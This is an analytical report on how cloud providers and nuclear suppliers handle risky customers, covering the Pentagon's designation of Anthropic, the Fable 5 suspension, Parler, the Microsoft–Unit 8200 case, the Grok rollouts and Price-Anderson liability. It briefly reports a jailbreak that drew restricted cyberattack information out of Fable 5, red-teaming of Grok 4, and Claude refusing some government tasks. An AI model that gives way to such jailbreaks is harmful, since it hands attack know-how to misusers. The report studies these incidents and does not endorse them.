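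That passage has limits as evidence. Microsoft was trying to persuade a judge that the designation was harmful, so it had every reason to describe the harm in strong terms. It also kept selling Claude. And it feared the government's label and a possible future ban on commercial dealings, which Hegseth had promised, so the passage is weak evidence of whether Microsoft fears an accident.

Amazon and Google were less visible in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists about a dozen outside groups that supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in March. They included four technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities, but none of the three cloud companies under its own name. In April the Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed another brief for Anthropic there,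 with two of the lawyers who had represented Microsoft in San Francisco. A supplier can oppose the Pentagon through a trade association without signing anything itself, but it is unclear whether Amazon or Google did so.

### The California ruling

Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to switch to another AI vendor (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she made the block on the § 3252 designation permanent.

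The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's criticism of the Pentagon and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech. It also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

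Lin gave several reasons for doubting that officials really feared sabotage. They set out their whole rationale in one four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures Anthropic challenged. They first argued that Anthropic could secretly access Claude once it was running in a military system, but later backed away from that argument. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before the designation, and the Pentagon was still trying to agree on a contract immediately after it.

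For suppliers, the most important part of the ruling was about the ban on unrelated business. Lin called it a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the real target, and held that Hegseth had no statutory authority to impose it. Microsoft's lawyers had reached the same conclusion five months earlier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, FASCSA. It weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during the war with Iran. As Microsoft had explained in the San Francisco case, the designation also imposed costs on contractors that had built Claude into their products. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September.

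Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and government users had seen it refuse tasks. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

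The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with good intentions, but thought intentions irrelevant under FASCSA because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

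The two courts therefore disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, but much of the difference between their rulings came from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while FASCSA covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the D.C. Circuit majority took to include an American company that openly limits what its product does. Lin also emphasised that Anthropic could not interfere with Claude Gov after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could offer updates.

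Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being called a national security threat. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the majority cited. On the other side, the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. That worry is reasonable for a military that depends on one model, though the Pentagon could also have addressed it by buying from another vendor.

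The ruling could make cloud companies wary of including some terms in their own contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills might now count as a supply chain risk. A provider that reserves the right to suspend a model after a safety incident could face the same question. If the Pentagon uses that model, officials could object to the provider's right to suspend it, as they objected to Anthropic's restrictions.

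### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

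*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to deny a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. The court had not announced a decision by then.

The FASCSA designation applies until the court changes its ruling. National Law Review advises defence contractors to keep looking for direct and indirect uses of Claude and to expect demands to certify or remove them. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. A cloud company can therefore do roughly what Microsoft said in March it could do, even though Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

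### Why suppliers could separate their customers

The three cloud companies withdrew Claude from customers working for the Pentagon, or prepared to, and kept the rest of their business with Anthropic. They could do this because they knew which customers those were and could change what those customers received. The Pentagon also had no legal power to demand more, and few other customers seem to have shared its objection.

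The suppliers' response is therefore weak evidence about their fear of reputational spillover. They stopped supplying Claude for defence work because the law required it. Where they had a choice, they kept Anthropic, even though the president had publicly called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Either they thought few other customers would leave, or Anthropic was worth more to them than the customers who might leave.

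### The suspension of Fable 5

Separation worked much less well in June, when the government acted against a particular model because of a possible security flaw. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. Presumably it could not check the nationality of every employee at every business that used them. Its other models stayed online.

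The government was concerned about a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way of getting the model to ignore its safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that it had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, citing Semafor, adds that officials suspected a group linked to China of using the technique. Anthropic disputed this, and it is unclear what evidence the officials had.

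The warning apparently came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, whose researchers had reportedly used a series of prompts to obtain restricted information about cyberattacks. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites one unnamed source who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took their concerns to senior officials that week. Amazon did not confirm the details, and its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

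If these reports are right, Amazon did more about the safety of a developer's model than any supplier is known to have done after the July break-ins, even though it stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. One possible motive is fear of blame. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, so the company would have looked negligent if it had said nothing and criminals had then used Fable 5 through Bedrock.

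Amazon may have had other motives. If, as Politico's source said, the government had asked Amazon for feedback, Amazon may simply have been responding. Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude, and runs data centres that hackers might attack using a better AI model. None of the reports says that Amazon wanted a ban, or that it suspended Fable 5 on Bedrock before the government acted.

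The government let selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models. Neither Anthropic nor the government explained what had changed technically.

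### What the suspension cost resellers

The suspension also applied to partner platforms such as Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). It lasted longer for resellers than for Anthropic. When Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, it had yet to return to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude*.

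Amazon, Google and Microsoft have not said what they lost, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $43 million a day. Over 18 days, those sales would total roughly $780 million for all Claude models. If customers cancelled a tenth of that because Fable 5 was unavailable, and the cloud companies normally kept a fifth of each sale, they would have lost about $16 million between them. Both fractions are guesses, but the true loss was probably small for companies of their size, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days and customers could still use older models.

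Businesses that had already built products on Fable 5 may have had a harder time. Hyperstack's *What the Anthropic Fable 5 Shutdown Tells Every Non-US AI Builder* (2026) argues that these businesses have to answer to their own customers for the broken products and pay to rebuild them. Hyperstack sells a rival cloud service and gives no figures for their losses.

### After a safety failure

If a model caused serious harm, a cloud company could not rely on removing it for one customer while still offering it to others. Removing Claude met the Pentagon's demand because the Pentagon wanted it out of its systems. A hospital that had lost its records to an AI agent would want the records back and compensation. Other hospitals on the same cloud might ask whether the agent could reach their data, even if they had never bought the model, and switching it off for the first hospital would not address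 that concern.

An accident would also give the supplier less warning. Hegseth said which customers had to stop using Claude, and Microsoft's lawyers could study the notices. After an accident, a supplier would have to guess how many customers were worried and what would satisfy them. People who admired Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms would not have that reason to support it after an accident, so keeping the developer as a customer might do the supplier more harm.

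Cloud providers would probably find it easier to separate one model from another than one customer from another. During the Fable 5 suspension, they kept selling older Claude models and renting chips to Anthropic. After an accident, a provider could likewise withdraw only the model that failed, or only that model's ability to act inside customers' systems, and lose far less than if it dropped the developer. But if the developer's security had failed, or all its models shared the flaw, the provider would have to consider dropping the developer altogether.

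## Customers that cloud providers have dropped or delayed

Cloud providers sometimes cut off customers who misuse their services. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, and Microsoft disabled services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. Neither customer was an AI developer. In the closest case involving a frontier developer, Microsoft waited 82 days after the 2025 release of xAI's Grok 4 to put the model on general sale, reportedly because the Grok chatbot had praised Hitler.

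### Parler

Parler removed as few posts as possible and attracted conservatives, conspiracy theorists and people whom Facebook and Twitter had banned. It had rented servers from AWS since 2018. BuzzFeed News reported, citing several sources, that Parler's bill had grown from almost nothing to more than $300,000 a month, or about $3.6 million a year. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, roughly 3,000 times as much.

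On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Two days later Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, and people rushed to join Parler in case he moved there. Parler later acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence", according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). On 9 January Amazon gave notice that it would suspend Parler's account late the next day, and Parler went offline overnight.

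Amazon wrote to Parler that it had reported 98 posts inciting violence over several weeks, and that Parler had left much of this material online. Amazon did not believe that Parler's plan to have volunteers find such posts would work. It also complained that Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had publicly denied feeling responsible. Amazon offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move to other servers.

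Some of the pressure came from Amazon employees, who called publicly for a ban on Parler and filed internal complaints. A petition also gathered thousands of signatures. Google had already suspended Parler from its app store, and Apple removed it on the day Amazon gave notice. If Amazon had kept hosting Parler, it would soon have been the most prominent technology company still keeping it online.

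Parler sued on 11 January and asked the court to order Amazon to restore its service. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a serious breach. The court found that three other clauses let Amazon act at once:

- Section 4.2 made Parler responsible for keeping its users' content within Amazon's policies.
- Section 6 let Amazon suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer was in breach.
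- Section 7.2(b)(ii) let Amazon end the contract immediately, with no time to fix anything, whenever it had the right to suspend.

Parler did not deny that some posts broke the policies, so the judge refused the order on 21 January. She also saw almost no evidence for Parler's claim that Amazon was conspiring with Twitter to remove a competitor. Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service, though it had signed a contract to do so a month earlier.

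Amazon's acceptable use policy also banned activities that may harm "our operations or reputation", so Amazon had considered the reputational risk from customers when it wrote its standard terms. But in its letter to Parler, Amazon relied on the danger of violence. According to Rosenblatt and Dolmetsch (2021), an Amazon executive told the court that the company had "real concern about this content leading to more violence", especially given threats about the coming presidential inauguration.

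The timing fits either motive, because after 6 January violent posts on Parler looked much more dangerous and hosting them looked much worse. Amazon had already known of such posts for weeks and could apparently have suspended Parler under the same clauses in December. Matze claimed that Amazon had seemed keen to expand the relationship, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. The court considered Amazon's right to suspend Parler but learned little about its motive, because it ruled before either side had to hand over internal documents.

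Suspending Parler also carried risks for Amazon. Some users responded by discussing violence against the company, and one suggested that someone with explosives training attack its data centres.

### The Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The Guardian's sources said Azure held recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms of service prohibited such use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

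On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from the Guardian's coverage identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications.

The investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the ministry's data, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not open their files in this kind of inquiry. These records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including details of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

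Microsoft learned only from journalists how a customer was using its servers. A provider might likewise learn nothing about a dangerous model from its billing records until a member of the developer's staff leaked information.

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Similarly, it later withdrew Claude from the Pentagon but kept selling it to everyone else. Microsoft has not published how much the disabled services earned.

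Microsoft employees had pressed the company to cut ties with the Israeli military, and a dozen lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests about its involvement in the war, according to a photo caption in The New Arab. The Associated Press had published its own investigation into the military's use of Microsoft's technology in February, according to the AP story that accompanies the photo. Microsoft acted more than seven months after that first major report, though the August report described a much more specific misuse.

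Smith said Microsoft acted on the principle that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also told employees that they shared an interest in privacy because of "the business value it creates" when customers trust Microsoft's services, which comes close to admitting a concern about other customers. A bank might reasonably worry about a cloud company that tolerates spying on phone calls. But it would dislike the company opening a customer's files even more, which explains why Microsoft would not open the ministry's. Fear of losing customers' trust can therefore limit how closely a provider inspects the customers it is worried about.

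The Guardian's intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. EFF, a digital rights group, says Amazon never acknowledged a request from the group. If the move went ahead, Microsoft ended its own connection to the surveillance, but the surveillance continued on a competitor's servers.

### Grok 4 on Azure

Microsoft added Grok 3 to its Foundry marketplace on 19 May 2025, according to its *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025). Days earlier, Grok had alarmed users with answers about South Africa that reflected a conspiracy theory, which its developer, xAI, blamed on an "unauthorised modification", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft strikes deal with Musk to host Grok AI* (2025). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, still welcomed xAI's founder, Elon Musk, to the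 company's annual developer conference that week, by video or in person. Musk was suing Microsoft at the time as part of his case against OpenAI.

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler and antisemitic comments on X, Musk's social network. xAI released Grok 4 the next day, according to PolitiFact's list of the chatbot's worst moments that year.

A month later, Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, reported that the posts had "set off alarm bells" inside Microsoft just as it was preparing to launch Grok 4. Unnamed sources told him that Microsoft had spent July red teaming the model, or attacking it to find weaknesses, and one called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft was planning a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch, and would not comment on the record.

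Microsoft put Grok 4 on general sale on 29 September 2025, announcing it in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*. The announcement described a month of joint safety work with xAI and a content filter that was on by default. Microsoft warned buyers that Grok 4 "is not a deploy and forget model". Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* that a private preview had come first.

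Microsoft published its test results in a model card, a document that describes a model's uses and risks. The card, *Grok 4* (2025), rates the model "less aligned" than others that Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly through Azure. The model had a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks. Microsoft told customers to use safety instructions and a content filter, and to run their own tests before putting Grok 4 into a product.

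Oracle, by comparison, sold the same models without any reported hesitation. It began offering Grok on 17 June 2025 and announced the same day that xAI would use Oracle's data centres to train and run future models (Oracle, 2025). The table shows when each company first offered three of the models.

| Model | Microsoft | Oracle | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19 May 2025 | 17 June 2025 | Microsoft, by 29 days |
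| Grok 4 | 29 September 2025 | 23 July 2025 | Oracle, by 68 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 February 2026 | 21 January 2026 | Oracle, by 29 days |

Oracle's *OCI Generative AI now supports xAI Grok 4* (2025), dated two weeks after xAI released the model, praises its performance and does not mention the antisemitic posts. Oracle could offer Grok 4 by then, so technical difficulty probably doesn't explain Microsoft's wait, although the two platforms may need different amounts of work. Microsoft could also add models quickly, since Warren reports that it usually offered OpenAI's new models on the day of release and had rushed to add one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

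The dates show a delay, and Microsoft's own documents show that it tested the model and disliked some of the results. The claim that the Hitler posts caused the delay is based on Warren's sources. It is plausible because the posts appeared just before the planned launch. Musk's lawsuit is a weaker explanation because it had not prevented the launch of Grok 3 in May.

If the posts did cause the delay, Microsoft may have feared that a bank or hospital would buy Grok 4 and be harmed by it, or that people would associate Microsoft with a chatbot that praised Hitler. The private preview and the filters address the first worry better than the second, because Microsoft eventually sold the model under xAI's name.

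The 82-day delay to Grok 4 probably cost Microsoft little. Microsoft has not published its revenue from Grok, but at an assumed $100 million a year, the delay would have cost about $22 million in revenue, or 0.03% of the $75 billion that Azure took in during Microsoft's 2025 financial year.

### The sexualised images of January 2026

Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, Grok produced and publicly shared about 3 million sexualised images of people without their consent, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). About 23,000 of them probably depicted children.

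Fortune (2026) reported that a European Commission spokesman called the output illegal and "appalling", and that the Paris prosecutor widened an existing investigation of X. Eight US senators wrote to X and other AI companies on 13 January. Ten days later, 35 state attorneys general urged xAI to do more to protect the public, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).

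Campaigners looking for a company that could put pressure on xAI chose the app stores. UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X. This fits Wang and Laufer's idea that blame spreads when people easily connect two companies. Anyone who installed Grok on a phone had seen Apple's or Google's store, but few would have known that Microsoft and Oracle sold Grok to businesses.

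Searches found no public statement from Microsoft or Oracle about the images. On 21 January, less than two weeks after the period the OECD's count covered, Oracle put another xAI model on general sale. Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.1 Fast in OCI Generative AI* (2026) recommends the model for customer support and research.

Microsoft followed in February, with more restrictions. Microsoft's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers* (2026) describes the addition of the model to a tool that businesses use to build AI agents. The model was available only in the United States, and each customer's administrator had to switch it on. xAI hosted this version outside Microsoft's systems. If it caused trouble, Microsoft could point out that the customer had chosen it and xAI had run it.

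On 27 February Microsoft declared Grok 4 ready for customers to use at scale and added Grok 4.1 Fast to Foundry. Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*, warned of an increased risk of explicit or harmful content and announced a built-in safety prompt that customers could not disable. In *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, the model card for one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, Microsoft rates that version "less safe" than the other models it had tested and sold directly. Microsoft requires customers to use a content filter and acknowledges that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

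These restrictions may have been unrelated to the images. Microsoft had warned about explicit content in its Grok 4 model card the previous September, and its tests of Grok 4.1 Fast gave it a separate reason for caution. The version in that card produces only text, so it could not have made the pictures that caused the scandal, and Microsoft could reasonably treat them as a failure of a different product.

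Oracle and Microsoft both continued their relationships with xAI. In May 2026, Oracle boasted in *What's New in AI* (2026) that it had offered Grok 4.3 one day after the model's release. Microsoft began selling Grok 4.6, a newer flagship model, on 26 August, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

### The cases compared

| | Parler, Amazon | Israeli unit, Microsoft | Grok 4, Microsoft | Grok after the images, Microsoft and Oracle |
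|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capitol riot and violent posts | Report that Azure held recordings from mass surveillance | Antisemitic posts, according to unnamed sources | About 3 million sexualised images |
| Action | Suspended the whole account | Disabled some storage and AI services | Tested, ran a private preview, then sold with a filter | Both added new models; Microsoft imposed restrictions |
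| Contract clause | Sections 4.2, 6 and 7.2, with the acceptable use policy | Standard terms, which bar mass surveillance of civilians | None known | None known |
| Time from publicity to action | 4 days after the riot | 50 days after the Guardian's report | Delay began in July and ended 83 days after the posts | No suspension |
| Who applied pressure | Staff and petitioners, after Google and Apple had acted | Journalists and staff | Press coverage; no campaign aimed at Microsoft known | Regulators and campaigners, mostly aimed at xAI, X and the app stores |
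| Revenue at stake | Over $300,000 a month | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Stated reason | Risk of more violence | No technology for mass surveillance of civilians | Safety for business users; no public mention of the posts | No statement on the images found |

One explanation for this pattern is that providers cut off a customer when it is small and a contract clause clearly covers its specific misuse, but seek limits or a delay when the customer is large.

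Parler fits best, and the earlier formula shows why a customer's size would matter so much. Suppose the diversified provider in that example, whose other business is worth $2 trillion, sees a 1% chance of a scandal over a customer like Parler. Three years of Parler's fees come to about $11 million, so the provider should drop that customer if the scandal would destroy more than about 0.05% of its other business. At the same 1% chance, the provider should give up $20 billion from a frontier developer only if the scandal would destroy all of its other business.

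The Israeli case fits this pattern less clearly. The misuse was specific and Microsoft's terms prohibited it, but nobody outside the two organisations knows how much the unit spent. Microsoft may have cut off only some services because the ministry was a valuable customer, or because it found evidence of misuse only in those services.

xAI's size as a customer does not by itself explain why Microsoft delayed Grok 4 instead of refusing to sell it. Microsoft mainly resold xAI's models, which were a few among thousands in its marketplace, so it probably could have done without xAI's business. Oracle had more to lose, since xAI also rented its data centres, but it did not visibly delay Grok 4 or announce special limits.

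A simpler explanation for the Grok case is that Microsoft could add filters, warnings and a safety prompt before its own customers used the model. The antisemitic posts had appeared on X, outside Azure. Amazon had no similar option with Parler, because only Parler could moderate its users' posts.

Contract clauses seem to matter less as a cause. Amazon's terms covered Parler's posts weeks before the suspension, and Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance well before August 2025. A clause lets the provider act quickly and defend itself in court, but in both cases the provider seems to have acted because of new evidence or a new danger, together with publicity.

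The AI agent break-ins of 2026 are harder to explain this way. The misuse was specific and standard policies prohibit it, yet no supplier publicly suspended OpenAI or Anthropic. This suggests that being a large customer does offer protection, unless the two developers had negotiated different clauses.

OpenAI and Parler differed in how they responded to the problem as well as in size. OpenAI published reports on the attack and paused training after a later incident, whereas Parler's chief executive had denied responsibility while violent posts stayed online. A provider may be more patient with a customer that tries to fix the problem, whatever its size. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a small AI developer cooperated fully after an accident, or a large one refused to.

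Very little evidence supports the second half of the explanation. No supplier is known to have responded to a safety failure by limiting or delaying a developer that was one of its largest customers. Microsoft's treatment of Grok 4 shows that a cloud company will delay a frontier developer's product when the delay costs it little money, but it gives little idea of what Microsoft would do if OpenAI's next model produced equally bad results and billions of dollars depended on the launch.

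### Refusals that nobody sees

All these cases became public because somebody had a reason to talk. Parler sued, journalists had sources in Israeli intelligence, and people familiar with Microsoft's plans spoke to Warren. When a cloud company turns down an applicant before signing a contract, the public is less likely to find out. The company does not have to announce the decision, and the applicant may keep quiet because the news could frighten other suppliers.

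After Amazon, Google and Apple publicly dropped Parler, Matze said that "most of our other vendors" had done so too, but he did not name them (quoted in Vincent, 2021, *Parler goes offline after Amazon drops AWS support*). Even in this well-known case, then, outsiders cannot examine several of the suspensions, and some of those vendors may have acted mainly to avoid being associated with Parler.

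The missing cases could make providers look less cautious than they are. Suppose that in one year they reject 40 risky customers before signing, privately agree limits with 10 more and publicly suspend two. Someone relying on news reports would find only two of the 52 cases. (The numbers are invented, and the real number of hidden cases could be zero.)

The gap in evidence could also make providers seem stricter with small customers than with large ones. A provider can easily demand safety tests in private, but suspending a large developer would be almost impossible to hide because its products would stop working. If large customers usually accept such demands, outsiders will see only small customers being punished, even if providers are equally strict with both. Likewise, providers may seem to act only after bad publicity because researchers rarely hear about cases that received none.

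A count of rejected applicants would need to include the reasons, because providers also turn customers away when they doubt that a start-up can pay, lack spare chips or must obey sanctions. The most informative records would be internal emails in which staff compared a customer's fees with the risk to other business, before the provider had to justify its decision to the public.

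## Nuclear suppliers and liability law in the United States and India

Reactor makers left a fuller public record of their reluctance to take on risk than cloud providers have, because they had to ask Congress for protection. In the 1950s General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse were leading American reactor makers that also sold light bulbs and household appliances. If one of their reactors failed, victims could have claimed against the company's other assets. Congress removed most of that risk in 1957. India, by contrast, exposed suppliers to liability for accidents in 2010, then reversed that policy in December 2025.

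### The hearings of 1956 and 1957

During the Second World War, companies built and ran nuclear plants for the US government. The government often promised to cover their losses from an accident, because ordinary insurers would not. A 1954 law let companies own reactors, but left it unclear who would pay if one failed.

*Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) summarises the testimony on nuclear liability that a congressional committee heard in May 1956. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse complained that the company's indemnities for its work on naval reactors depended on the government having funds available, did not cover claims that arose after the work was finished, and left out Westinghouse's suppliers. Francis McCune of GE wanted the new law to cover government plants as well as private ones. Ambrose Kelly, a lawyer for a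 group of fire insurers, thought private owners should buy enough insurance for "normal losses" and the government should cover the rest.

This testimony is only moderate evidence that the companies were afraid. A company asking for free protection has reason to exaggerate, and Westinghouse was already working on naval reactors under the indemnities it disliked. Brown also wrote his history for a group of contractors that wanted the protection renewed. But officials seem to have believed the companies. According to minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw nuclear power, its staff drafted a bill assuming that companies would not build and run reactors without more protection than private insurers could offer.

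One bill before Congress would have had the government cover the liability of owners, designers and manufacturers without limit. Another would have capped liability at twice what the plant cost to build, so victims of an accident at a $50 million plant could have recovered no more than $100 million in total. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in September 1957, combined public money with a cap on liability.

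### Who pays for an accident

The U.S. *Public Law 85-256* (1957) required the owner of a large reactor to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, then about $60 million. The government covered the next $500 million, and nobody owed victims anything beyond the combined $560 million.

Suppliers got this protection because the definition of "person indemnified" included both the reactor's owner and "any other person who may be liable". Someone hurt because of a faulty GE valve could still sue GE, but the owner's insurance and the government would pay. Lawyers call this economic channelling. Many other countries use legal channelling, which lets victims claim only from the operator.

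In 1975 Congress began replacing government funding with industry funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of coverage as of February 2025. Each site carries $500 million of insurance. Above that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the cost equally, up to $165.9 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge. Those payments could total about $15.8 billion, bringing total coverage to $16.3 billion.

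Suppose an accident at one reactor does $20 billion of damage to the public.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $0.5 billion | The site's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Next $15.8 billion | Owners of all 95 large reactors | $15.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Remainder | Whoever Congress decides, if anyone | $3.7 billion | $20 billion |

The company that built the reactor pays nothing to the victims. In the second layer, the owner of the failed reactor pays $165.9 million, the same amount per reactor as every other owner, and also loses the reactor. Owners owe at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims could wait more than six years for all the money.

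None of this has been seriously tested, because no American accident has led to payments beyond what the first layer of insurance covers. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to more claims than any other American accident, and the payments came to about $71 million. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion in damage.

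American nuclear suppliers can have to help pay compensation for accidents abroad. The United States belongs to an international fund that adds to compensation when a member country's own scheme runs out, and US law makes suppliers pay the American share. In early 2025, the Department of Energy was still working out the formula for these payments. A company can budget for a levy like this much more easily than for a lawsuit of unknown size.

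### What contractors did when the protection lapsed

Between August 1987 and August 1988, the Department of Energy could not offer Price-Anderson cover on new contracts because Congress had let the department's authority to do so expire. It could offer only an indemnity under another statute, and that indemnity did not automatically extend to subcontractors and suppliers.

In October 1987 GE told the department that it would not accept a contract for a nuclear power system on those terms. The refusal is better evidence than the 1956 testimony because GE was turning down work. But it may also have been a bargaining move, because Congress had not yet decided whether to restore the protection. A senator cited GE's decision during the debate.

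Three other contractors signed contracts without Price-Anderson cover. The University of California would otherwise have had to close the three national laboratories it ran, including Los Alamos. EG&G renewed its contract for the Nevada nuclear test site, and Associated Universities renewed its contract for Brookhaven National Laboratory.

All three were already running the sites, while GE was apparently considering a new project. This fits the earlier argument that a supplier finds it harder to refuse when that means abandoning an existing project. But the comparison covers only four contractors, and GE may have had more or less to lose than the others.

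Brown also reports that several contractors declined to work on Soviet-designed reactors after the department refused to indemnify them. In the 1980s GAO, Congress's auditing agency, concluded that industry would not accept the risk of an accident without adequate financial protection. GAO's conclusion is stronger evidence than the contractors' own statements, because GAO had nothing to gain from an indemnity.

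Expected losses alone don't easily explain these refusals. Suppose a contract would earn $50 million in profit for a company worth $50 billion, but carries a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that would bankrupt it. The expected loss is $5 million, a tenth of the profit, so under the formula in the section on suppliers' losses, the company should sign. Many boards would still refuse, because they give the risk of bankruptcy much more weight than its expected loss. The formula may therefore understate how cautious a diversified company becomes when an accident threatens the whole business.

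These companies mainly feared legal liability. The testimony and contract disputes are about who would pay victims, and hardly about whether customers would stop buying GE's other products. The American record is therefore good evidence that diversified suppliers fear lawsuits that could reach all their assets, but weak evidence that they fear damage to the reputation of their other businesses.

### India's 2010 law

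India and the United States agreed in 2005 to cooperate on civil nuclear power. American companies hoped to sell reactors, but in 2010 India passed a liability law that they strongly disliked.

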